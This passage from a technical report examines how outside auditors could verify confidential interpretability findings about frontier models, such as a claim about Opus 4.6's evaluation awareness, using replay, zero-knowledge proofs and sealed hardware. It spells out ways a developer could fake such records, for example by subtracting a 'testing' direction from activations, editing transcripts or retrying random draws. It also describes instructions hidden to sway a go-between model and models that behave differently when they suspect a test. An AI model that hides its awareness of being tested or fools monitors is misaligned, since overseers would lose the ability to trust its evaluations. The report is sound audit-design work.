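This makes no difference to a claim about one fixed input, but it can undermine a claim about a rate. Suppose Opus 4.6 says in a transcript that it suspects a test. The developer deletes that sentence and runs the model over the edited text. The new activations are genuine, and if they still contain signs of suspicion, the transcript would now count as unspoken awareness. A developer who wanted a lower rate could replace transcripts that show suspicion with bland ones written by hand.

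Token-DiFR, from the same paper, tests whether the model generated the recorded tokens. The replayer uses the original sampling seed to recompute the Gumbel-Max totals, the highest of which determines the token at each position. The score is the gap between the highest total and the recorded token's total. This gap is nearly always zero in an honest run.

Token-DiFR needs up to 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. It needs far more tokens than Activation-DiFR because a quantized model often picks the same token as the original, and matching tokens provide no direct evidence. It detects a wrong seed after about 100 to 500 tokens.

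Deleting one sentence might not change the average much, so the replayer should also check the largest gaps. The auditor should assign the seeds, since a developer that chooses them could generate many transcripts and keep the ones it prefers.

Both methods need the weights, so an auditor without them has to trust the replayer's report and trust that the developer gave the replayer the model it released. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for computer networks whose operators do not trust one another, uses replay for routine checks and zero-knowledge proofs when replay can't settle a dispute.

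### What a zero-knowledge proof would establish

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the model's architecture, the test texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed number are public, while the weights and activations stay secret. An auditor who checks the proof learns that the committed weights give that number on those texts. If the number were a probe's average score, the proof would be close to what a confidential interpretability record needs.

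*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer. Each layer's proof includes commitments to that layer's input and output activations, and the output commitment must match the next layer's input commitment. In principle, a developer could open the commitment at layer 40 to give the auditor activations that the chain of proofs links to the input tokens.

Cryptographic proofs of inference take a lot of computation because the prover has to do cryptographic work for every elementary step of the model's computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the typical overhead at a thousandfold or more. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to make its commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. If every token of a 2,000-token reply needed its own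 proof, the proofs would take about 18 days and the commitments another 23.

Proving an interpretability record should take much less computation because its text is fixed, so a single pass gives the activations at every position. The proof can also stop at the layer the reader uses. If that is layer 40 of 60, the prover can skip a third of the layers. Even without skipping layers, 400 transcripts at 803 seconds each would take 3.7 days on one machine.

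That estimate is for a 13-billion-parameter model, and frontier models are probably much larger. Longer transcripts also increase proving time, though less than proportionally at first. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) timed proofs for one attention step of GPT-2, a small model. Increasing the text 16-fold, from 16 to 256 tokens, tripled the proving time. But attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so proving time should rise more steeply for transcripts of several thousand tokens.

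The proof must also cover the probe or natural language autoencoder that interprets the activations. A linear probe adds only a dot product for each activation. The Opus 4.6 method would need proofs for 20,000 explanations, which would take about 186 days at 803 seconds each, not counting any proof that the software sampled the tokens correctly. Full proofs are therefore much more practical for probes than for natural language autoencoders.

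### Committing to every layer and proving a few

Lim and Yong reduce the cost by proving only a random part of the computation:

1. The developer makes a copy of the model that uses only integers, and commits to its weights.
2. The developer runs the copy, divides the computation into chunks of about half a layer, and commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks.
3. Only then does a random draw choose which chunks to prove. The first and last chunks are always included, which ties the proof to the prompt and the answer.
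4. The developer proves the arithmetic inside those chunks.
5. The auditor checks the proofs against the commitments, without needing the weights.

They completed one run with Llama-2-70B, an open model with 80 layers:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Make the integer copy and commit to its weights, once per model | 5.4 hours |
| Run the integer copy on the text | 13.5 hours |
| Commit to the boundaries of all 163 chunks and prove five | 21 minutes |
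| Check the proof | 46 seconds |

The computer had 2 TB of memory, and the text could be at most eight tokens long, compared with 6,212 in the sample record. The integer run used only one processor thread, so better software could probably shorten it. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving seven of 47 chunks took 4.6 minutes and proving all 47 took 21 minutes. Most of the timings come from single runs. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol.

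In the 70B run, the commitments cover all 163 chunks but the proofs cover only five, so the activations for the other 158 may have been false when they were committed.

Suppose a developer wants to hide a model's evaluation awareness. The developer runs the 80-layer model correctly up to layer 20, subtracts a direction related to testing, and runs the remaining layers on the altered activations. Only one layer's result is false. If the auditor asks for proofs of eight randomly chosen layers, the chance of catching the false one is 8/80, or 10%.

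More generally, if *b* of *M* layers are false and the developer has to prove *s* random ones, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)*

where *C(M, s)* is the number of ways to choose *s* layers from *M*. With eight proofs for 80 layers, the chance is 19% for two false layers and 67% for ten. In Lim and Yong's 70B run, which drew three of 161 chunks besides the first and last, a single false chunk would have escaped 98% of the time.

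The auditor can improve the odds of catching a false layer by skipping the layers after the one the reader uses. If the reader uses layer 40, the auditor can draw all eight proofs from the first 40 layers and catch a single false layer 20% of the time. Checking only layer 40 would not be enough, because that layer could compute correctly on a false input.

The auditor is also more likely to catch a developer who falsifies several transcripts. In the earlier example, a dishonest developer had to change the result for ten of 200 test transcripts to create a five-point gap. If each of those ten contained one false layer, and the auditor drew eight of 80 layers at random for each transcript, the chance of catching at least one false layer would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 16 layers per transcript, it would be 89%.

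Combining transcripts into one proof saves time but can remove the advantage of separate random draws. Lim and Yong combined 12 short requests into one TinyLlama proof, which took 182 seconds instead of roughly 1,188 for separate proofs, but all 12 requests share one random draw. If the ten false transcripts were in the same batch and had the same false layer, the chance of catching the developer would fall back to 10%.

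The auditor must also control the timing of the draw. If the software derives the draw from the commitments alone, a developer can make a false commitment, see which chunks would be selected, and try again until the draw misses the false chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds. With the 70B settings, the first attempt would usually work. The auditor should therefore accept one set of commitments per record and supply fresh randomness only afterwards.

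Lim and Yong do not claim that their prototype is zero-knowledge, and its proofs may leak information about the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial model services, also proves a sample of the matrix multiplications but keeps the weights hidden.

### The integer copy and the original model

Systems like zkLLM produce proofs about integer arithmetic, but developers normally run language models in floating point. Lim and Yong's proof therefore applies to a fixed-point copy of the model, which represents decimal numbers as integers at a preset scale. The copy can behave differently from the original, and a valid proof would not show whether it does.

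Lim and Yong's first copy of TinyLlama wrote nonsense because the software had reduced the residual stream to 12 bits. When they raised this to about 24 bits, the copy's agreement with the original on the next token rose from 16% to about 90% in a small test. In a larger test, the two models picked the same most likely token at 85% of 334,705 positions. They did not measure agreement for the 70B model.

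They also compared the models' predictions rather than their activations, so the results do not show whether a probe would give the same verdict on both. To find out, the developer could measure the largest difference *e* between the two models' activations at the layer the probe reads. As with lossy compression, the verdict stays the same if the score's distance from the threshold is larger than *‖w‖ · e*. The auditor would have to trust the developer's value of *e* or ask someone with the weights to measure it again.

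Alternatively, the developer could derive the finding from the integer copy itself. The proof and the finding would then concern the same model, but not the one people use.

Even a proof about the copy may allow some error. Lim and Yong's system accepts a range of results for the steps that rescale activations inside the model. They cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations at each layer combine to steer a network's final output, so proving every layer to within a tolerance does not guarantee that the whole computation is correct.

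### Following random paths through the model

Anchuri and colleagues avoid heavy cryptography by having the developer reveal a few of the weights and activations. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and, for each run, a Merkle root of all the activations. The auditor picks a random value in the output. The developer then reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. After checking the arithmetic, the auditor picks one of the revealed values from the previous layer and repeats the process, layer by layer, until reaching the input.

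Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 MB. zkLLM's proof for the same model was 183 KB but took 388 seconds to produce on the same computer.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The method works best against a developer who runs a different model and submits that model's real activations. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version and found measurable differences on every path tested, although the early layers differed little. Neighbouring checkpoints of the same model might be harder to tell apart.

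In the main attempt to forge activations for Llama, none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing, but a cleverer attack might succeed. If a developer changes one value in a layer of 4,096 values, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change. For an interpretability record, the method is therefore better at detecting the wrong model than at detecting small edits to the right one.

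Each check also reveals some weights and activations, so the method does not currently suit a developer who must keep the weights secret. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge protection later.

### Linking the committed weights to the public service

Even a complete proof shows only that the activations came from the weights the developer committed to. The developer could still serve a different model under the name Opus 4.6. Random audits of the public service could expose this.

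*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a company publishes a commitment to its full-precision model. With each reply, the company commits to the logits that its service used to choose the tokens. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and reveals its identity only after getting the replies. The company must then prove how far the logits were from those of the committed model.

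The auditor looks for unusually large differences instead of an exact match, so the service does not need to use integer arithmetic. For Llama 3 70B, large differences appeared at 0.017% of tokens when the service ran the model in bfloat16 as stated, at 1.7% when it used an 8-bit format, and at 11% when it substituted a smaller model.

Individual audits often miss cheating. Across the models tested, the method caught between about 1% and 10% of replies produced in the 8-bit format, and at least 42% of those from a substituted model. But if a company cheats on a tenth of its requests and audits detect only 1% of the bad replies they check, about 3,000 audits would still have a 95% chance of catching the company. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest reply in 100,000 would raise an alarm, a figure they extrapolated from tests of only a few thousand requests.

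Recording the logits slowed the service by 1% or less. The prototype ran the check in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, instead of producing zero-knowledge proofs. The check was 400 to 900 times slower than ordinary inference.

To support the claim that the model in an interpretability finding's record is the one the public uses, IMMACULATE would need the record and the service to use the same commitment. It still would not check the recorded activations. Guo and colleagues also assume that a company cheats to save money, but a developer that wants a favourable safety finding may be willing to pay for extra computation.

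### Proving the explanation itself

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proves that an explanation follows from a confidential model. Its example is a bank that refuses a loan and has to explain why. The bank might use one model for the decision and another for the explanation, or choose settings that make a discriminatory decision look harmless.

The explanations in ExpProof come from LIME, a common method that runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the customer's data. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, and the largest coefficients indicate which facts mattered most. The bank first commits to its model, and the explanation settings are public or also committed. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, so neither can choose the altered versions alone. The bank then proves that it generated these versions correctly, ran the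 committed model on them and fitted the formula correctly.

With standard LIME, the proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. But the neural networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units each, so proving a verbalizer's explanations would be a far larger task. A linear probe is a more realistic target. The shared random number would be useful for choosing token positions or seeds.

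ExpProof cannot detect a model that its owner trained to give harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. The explanation would follow correctly from the committed model but still mislead the customer. More generally, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that cryptographic certificates can fail when their assumptions do not hold.

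### Comparing the methods

Except for replay and IMMACULATE, every method in the table also needs separate evidence that the committed weights are those of the released model.

| Method | Who or what the auditor must trust | Cost | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The replayer, and the developer's choice of weights to hand over | One pass over the text, plus short fingerprints | The model computes matching internal states on this text |
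| Replay with Token-DiFR | The same, plus control over the seeds | One pass over the text | The model probably wrote the text with the stated settings |
| Full zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | The proof system and its integer version of the model | 986 seconds to commit and 803 to prove, for 13 billion parameters | The committed weights produce the result |
| Sampled chunks (Lim and Yong) | The proof system, its setup and the timing of the random draw | 13.5 hours to run and 21 minutes to prove, for 70 billion parameters and at most eight tokens | The chosen chunks are correct, within the allowed error |
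| Sampled paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | The assumption that forged activations are hard to construct | 5.8 milliseconds to commit and a 3.4 MB proof, for 7 billion parameters; reveals some weights | A very different model probably did not produce the activations |
| IMMACULATE (Guo and colleagues) | The enclave, in the prototype | Up to 1% of the service's speed; each check 400 to 900 times slower than inference | The service probably runs the committed model on most requests |
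| ExpProof (Yadav and colleagues) | The proof system, and that the owner did not train the model to mislead | Up to 1.5 minutes for a tiny network with standard LIME | The explanation follows from the committed model |

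## Running the analysis inside sealed hardware

The developer's model and the auditor's code run together in a sealed machine that neither side can look into, and the machine signs a statement of what it ran. This is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, which are still too slow for checking most interpretability findings about large models, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the chip.

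### What a trusted execution environment does

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and its administrator. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and encrypts the enclave's memory, so anyone who copies it gets unreadable data. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to the GPU and the links between processors. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection covers activations as well as weights, prompts and generated tokens.

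As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it. These hashes are called measurements, and changing any layer changes its measurement. The chip signs the measurements with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The signed result is an attestation report. The auditor supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so the developer can't pass off an old report as new.

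A measurement is useful only if the auditor knows which software should produce it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and so the same hash.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that enclaves disable debugging tools, so nobody can monitor the model from outside while it runs. The software that captures activations therefore has to be part of the approved code.

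### A sealed audit, step by step

An audit of the rewritten claim about Opus 4.6 could follow the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe:

1. Either party rents the machine and starts the enclave. The only special power this gives them is to switch it off.
2. Both parties request an attestation report and compare it with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer supplies a mock model with the same interface as Opus 4.6, and the auditor uses it to write and test the analysis code.
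4. The developer encrypts the weights of Opus 4.6, the verbalizer and the grader so that only the enclave can read them, and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test prompts and the code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the plan, which lists the outputs that may leave. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave generates the transcripts, captures the activations, and verbalizes and grades them.
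7. The enclave releases the agreed outputs with a signed statement, then shuts down.

Reviewing code is awkward if the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The procedure was tried in 2026 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with one Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, supplied unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The procedure kept the prompts hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the evaluators.

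The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components was too much work, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI accepted this limitation. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that also covers what happens after the audit. It has six security goals:

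| Goal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed statement includes hashes of the weights and the model's code |
| Audit verifiability | The statement ties the result to an approved version of the audit |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the audit data stay secret |
| Transparency | Anyone can look up the hashes and rebuild the enclave's software |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one session remains for the next |
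| Output verifiability | Users can check that a reply came from the audited model |

If the model is too large for the enclave, a preparation step rounds its weights to fewer bits and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. The audit enclave then runs the auditor's code in a sandbox so that faulty or malicious code can't interfere with the attestation. It releases a single aggregate result and publishes the signed statement in a public log. An enclave that later serves the model to users checks the model's hash against the log before answering.

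The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use a GPU. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores without an enclave, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
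| GPU without an enclave, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the GPU.

At the prototype's speed, one machine would need about 63 days to generate the 10 million tokens of explanations behind the Opus 4.6 claim, and Opus is probably far larger than Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding to 4 bits is also a poor choice for interpretability, because few of the features Duan tracked in Gemma survived it. Both problems come from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

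### Capturing activations from GLM-5.1

In 2026 Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested interpretability tools in a GPU enclave on a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has open weights and about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Tinfoil, the company that hosted the test, published the measurements in a post, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Tinfoil sells enclaves, so it has an interest in the result.

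Pour Demain captured the activations with vllm-lens, a free add-on from the UK AI Security Institute for the model-serving program vLLM. *vLLM-Lens*, the developers' paper, explains that the add-on attaches a small piece of Python code, called a hook, to the chosen layers. It matches the activations in a batch to their requests, copies them to main memory and compresses them losslessly.

The tool can also steer the model, so an auditor could run causal experiments that stored activations do not allow. So far it works only on the residual stream, which is enough for linear probes and natural language autoencoders. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from GLM-5, an earlier model of similar size, in under six minutes on 20 GPUs outside an enclave.

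McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made runs with vllm-lens 33% to 38% slower. They break this down by configuration. The run times in seconds appear to come from a second model that they do not name:

| Configuration | No enclave | Enclave | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded GPU operations | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| No recording | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33.1% | Not given |
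| No recording, with vllm-lens | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. vLLM normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. A replay skips the Python hooks, so vllm-lens turns recording off, and the CPU must send a separate instruction for every operation. In an enclave, each instruction passes through an encrypted link, which causes most of the delay. Plain vLLM without recording slows down almost as much, so the hooks add only a few percentage points to the slowdown.

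These percentages compare runs with the same configuration, so they leave out the slowdown from turning recording off. For the unnamed model, that alone made runs about 3.5 times longer. A sealed run with activation capture took almost five times as long as an ordinary run, which would be acceptable for an audit of 400 transcripts but slow for live traffic. The slowdown may be smaller with large batches. In its developers' test with 1,000 prompts, vllm-lens was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM.

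Better software could remove much of the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers with hooks. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that puts the copying step inside the recorded sequence, so every replay repeats it. If this also works in an enclave, the slowdown for GLM-5.1 might drop close to 6.7%. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a page for an event held with Pour Demain, gives a slowdown of 5–7% for a model of this size. That matches the run with recorded operations, so it probably excludes activation capture.

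Pour Demain's test used a public model, so no developer had to risk secret weights. The Gemini pilot involved secret weights, but the evaluators received no activations. An audit of Opus 4.6 would have to use activations from a model whose weights are secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those in use.

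### What the signed statement adds to a record

A hash alone is no evidence of which model produced a file of activations. An enclave can supply that evidence, because the same approved software hashes the weights, runs them and hashes the results. One signed statement then ties together several fields of the record:

| Part of the statement | Fields it supports |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights | Model checkpoint, reader, grader |
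| Measurements of the software | Capture code, normalisation, counting rule, software versions |
| Hashes of the inputs | Prompts, token IDs, seeds |
| Hashes of the outputs | Activations, explanations, grades |

If the enclave also generates the transcripts, the developer can't edit them before the activations are captured. The chip measures only the software that loads at the start. The weights load later, so the enclave's software has to hash them and add the hash to the attestation report. The auditor should check that the code hashes the same copy of the weights that it runs.

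Neither the statement nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the loaded checkpoint is the one the public uses. The serving step in Attestable Audits would show this, but only if the developer also runs its public service in enclaves. Otherwise the auditor needs separate checks of the service, such as the random audits in IMMACULATE.

A valid statement also doesn't rule out selection, since a developer can do trial runs on its own machines first. But the auditor's prompts can stay secret even during the sealed run, which makes those trial runs less useful.

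### Objections to sealed audits

If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer misuses its certification keys, someone could forge reports. Trask and colleagues reply that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. They add that the chip's closed firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter it to target one audit. This is less reassuring if the developer is also the cloud provider, as Google was in the Gemini pilot.

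Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that the auditor can rely on the result if any one of the machines is sound. Each added machine also increases the developer's risk, because a single broken one can leak the weights.

Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as a computation's timing or power use. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own enclave-based design. Larger clusters may increase the risk, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still provides significant extra protection. ANSSI also warns that the technology is not enough on its own to secure an entire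 system.

The parties can reduce the risk by checking the firmware version in the attestation report and rejecting outdated firmware. They should also keep the machine at a neutral site, because a developer with physical access to the chip would have the opportunity and a motive to extract the signing key.

A developer will want to release as little as possible to protect the weights, but an auditor who receives only the rate of flagged explanations can't check the grades or notice that most of those explanations merely name a benchmark. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that returns analytical results without releasing the raw weights, and a controlled export path that limits leakage. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

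Limiting export size makes the weights harder to steal, but it does not protect small secrets, such as the number of layers. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 744-billion-parameter model take 744 GB. The 20,000 yes-or-no grades for the Opus 4.6 claim fit in 2.5 KB, so code that hid stolen weights in every grade would need about 300 million exports to copy such a model. Code that hid them in the 330 MB activation file would need about 2,250 exports.

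The most serious drawback for interpretability is probably the loss of open-ended exploration. In a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tested GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset (*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that was data transfer and computation. A researcher who follows up odd explanations or compares probes at many layers might need hundreds of approvals.

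The two sides could instead approve a whole class of analyses in advance, such as any linear probe at any layer, provided that only the scores leave the enclave. The auditor can also explore on an open model first and use the sealed session for the analyses that look promising. One advantage of approval is that an auditor could count the analyses behind a finding, at least those run in the enclave, because the 2024 system gave both sides a log of every action.

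### Remote queries and a model as go-between

An outsider can also analyse private data without sealed hardware if the owner runs the code. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried this with OpenMined on a private set of training data. The evaluator used mock data with the same structure to write and test a search for three biological agents. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on more than 200,000 real documents and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

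The search for the bacterium *subtilis* found 79% of the relevant documents, but the searches for influenza and for a respiratory virus found only 57% and 60%. Most of the documents those two searches returned were irrelevant. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure a method's accuracy beforehand, because this is hard to do on data they can't see. An auditor should likewise measure a probe's accuracy before sending it into an enclave.

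Remote queries protect the owner's data, but the evaluator had no proof that EleutherAI ran the agreed search on the promised data. EleutherAI lists providing such proof as future work, and a signed statement from an enclave could supply it.

*Agentic Witnessing* proposes putting a language model in the enclave to examine private material, such as a company's code, and give the auditor only yes-or-no answers. The model can follow up leads without human approval for each step, which would restore some of the freedom to explore. In the Opus 4.6 audit, it could read all 20,000 explanations and answer whether most of the flagged ones express suspicion or just name a benchmark.

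The developer could hide instructions in the material to make the go-between model give a favourable answer. *Agentic Witnessing* relies on a signed transcript, which would contain any such instructions, but someone has to read it to find them. If the go-between is an open-weight model, the developer can practise the attack on its own copy. A closed model is harder to practise on, but the developer and the auditor both have to trust the company that made it.

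## When an authentic record does not support the claim

If a sealed machine signed every step of the Opus 4.6 measurement, the auditor chose the prompts, and the developer left nothing out, the record would be authentic and complete. It could still mislead if the verbalizer's explanations were false, or if the developer drew the wrong conclusion from true ones.

### False statements in explanations

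Anyone can check a statement about the text a model has read, even though nobody can look up what the model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and judge whether the text supported them. For a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the verbalizer got the theme right but named a historical source that the passage does not mention. Overall, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

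The details may be missing from the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B recovered a text's general subject with 18% accuracy and specific facts with 6%, after correcting for chance. A verbalizer is a fluent language model, so it can invent plausible details where the activation has none.

The autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because a correct guess about what comes next would count as unsupported. The explanations were still useful, and a language model given only the explanation could pick the text's real continuation from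 ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. A real theme tends to persist from one token to the next, whereas an invented quotation probably changes. But checking for repetition can't reveal errors the verbalizer makes consistently, such as describing every exam question as a benchmark.

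The Opus 4.6 measurement barely uses these two rules of thumb, since a single explanation that names a benchmark is enough to flag a transcript. A developer could also store explanations for the ten tokens before each flagged token, so an auditor can see whether the suspicion recurs.

### Why good reconstruction does not make a sentence true

One way to test a claim is to delete it and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim, and both trends were noisy. They consider the test only a weak check on a single claim, and they tried it only on claims about the text, not about the model's thinking.

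Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them, and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can identify an activation without describing what the activation does. For example, an explanation might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. If someone replaced the stated purpose with a false one, the reconstruction score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

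Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of this point. If a verbalizer always swapped the words "test" and "conversation", and its reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a grader would flag the wrong transcripts. No reconstruction score, however high, can rule out such a swap.

A second reconstructor, trained without seeing the first pair's explanations, can help expose such private codes. Dingeto tried this on small artificial tasks where the facts were known. Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the coded statements with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with the independent one. Denamganaï made a similar swap with Anthropic's released autoencoders and found signs of a private code for Gemma-3-12B but not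 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from the explanations. For each of about 90 conversations per model, a language model wrote one true account and several false ones that changed a fact or two. A judge then ranked the accounts using only the explanation. It scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, on a scale where 0% is its result with shuffled explanations and 100% is a perfect ranking. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from.

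In another test, a hint in the prompt sometimes changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï identified these cases by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the verbalizer's explanations never mentioned it. An auditor should therefore not conclude that something is absent because a verbalizer does not mention it.

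### A reader that learned from false summaries

A 2026 robustness study on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much a verbalizer depends on the summaries it first learns to imitate. One autoencoder started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and another from summaries Claude had deliberately made false, such as one that placed the origin of a Latin American textile art in Portuguese fishing villages. Both then went through the same reconstruction training, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged their statements about 1,000 new texts.

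| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reconstruction training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its output was implausible, meaning not true of the text. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last words correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67.

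Reconstruction training removed useless additions. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. But it did little to correct false statements, and it made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful. Lek and colleagues saw a similar decline in three open models, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for Claude. The Qwen study used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so its percentages may not apply to Opus 4.6.

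The summaries still belong in the record, along with the prompt and the model that produced them. If a developer's summaries never mentioned tests, the finished verbalizer might rarely mention them either. A low rate of flagged transcripts could then come from the summaries rather than the model under study.

### Three tests of measured awareness

Anthropic's researchers couldn't observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they varied conditions that should make that belief more or less likely and checked whether measured awareness changed as expected.

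| Test | What the team did | Measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation against deployment | Compared 16 evaluations with real use, including requests flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around safeguards | Above 5% on 10 evaluations; low but not zero in real use |
| Steering | Added or subtracted a direction computed from two matched prompts, one of which told the model it was being tested | Rose with addition and fell with subtraction on all six evaluations |
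| More realistic prompts | Had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations | Equal or lower on all 11, with several differences within the noise |

One rewritten prompt turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The team also reanalysed an earlier steering experiment on nine evaluations. Measured awareness was almost zero on six of them before steering, and on the other three it fell steadily as the team subtracted more of the direction.

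These results are good evidence that the measure responds to something that differs between tests and real use, even when the model doesn't mention a test. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, that something could be benchmark formatting or the artificiality of the prompts rather than a belief. Rewriting the prompts removes those same cues, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Steering adds a direction related to testing to the activations that the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer could report that direction whatever the model believed.

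The tests also show only that the measure moves in the right direction. Suppose that in 10% of transcripts on one evaluation and 40% on another, the model actually suspects it is being tested. A measure that gives 2% and 16% would pass, and so would one that gives 30% and 90%.

Even comparisons between evaluations are reliable only if the measure misses a similar share of cases in each. The blackmail test gives reason for caution, because there the measure missed suspicion that the model had stated explicitly.

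### Two explanations of one network

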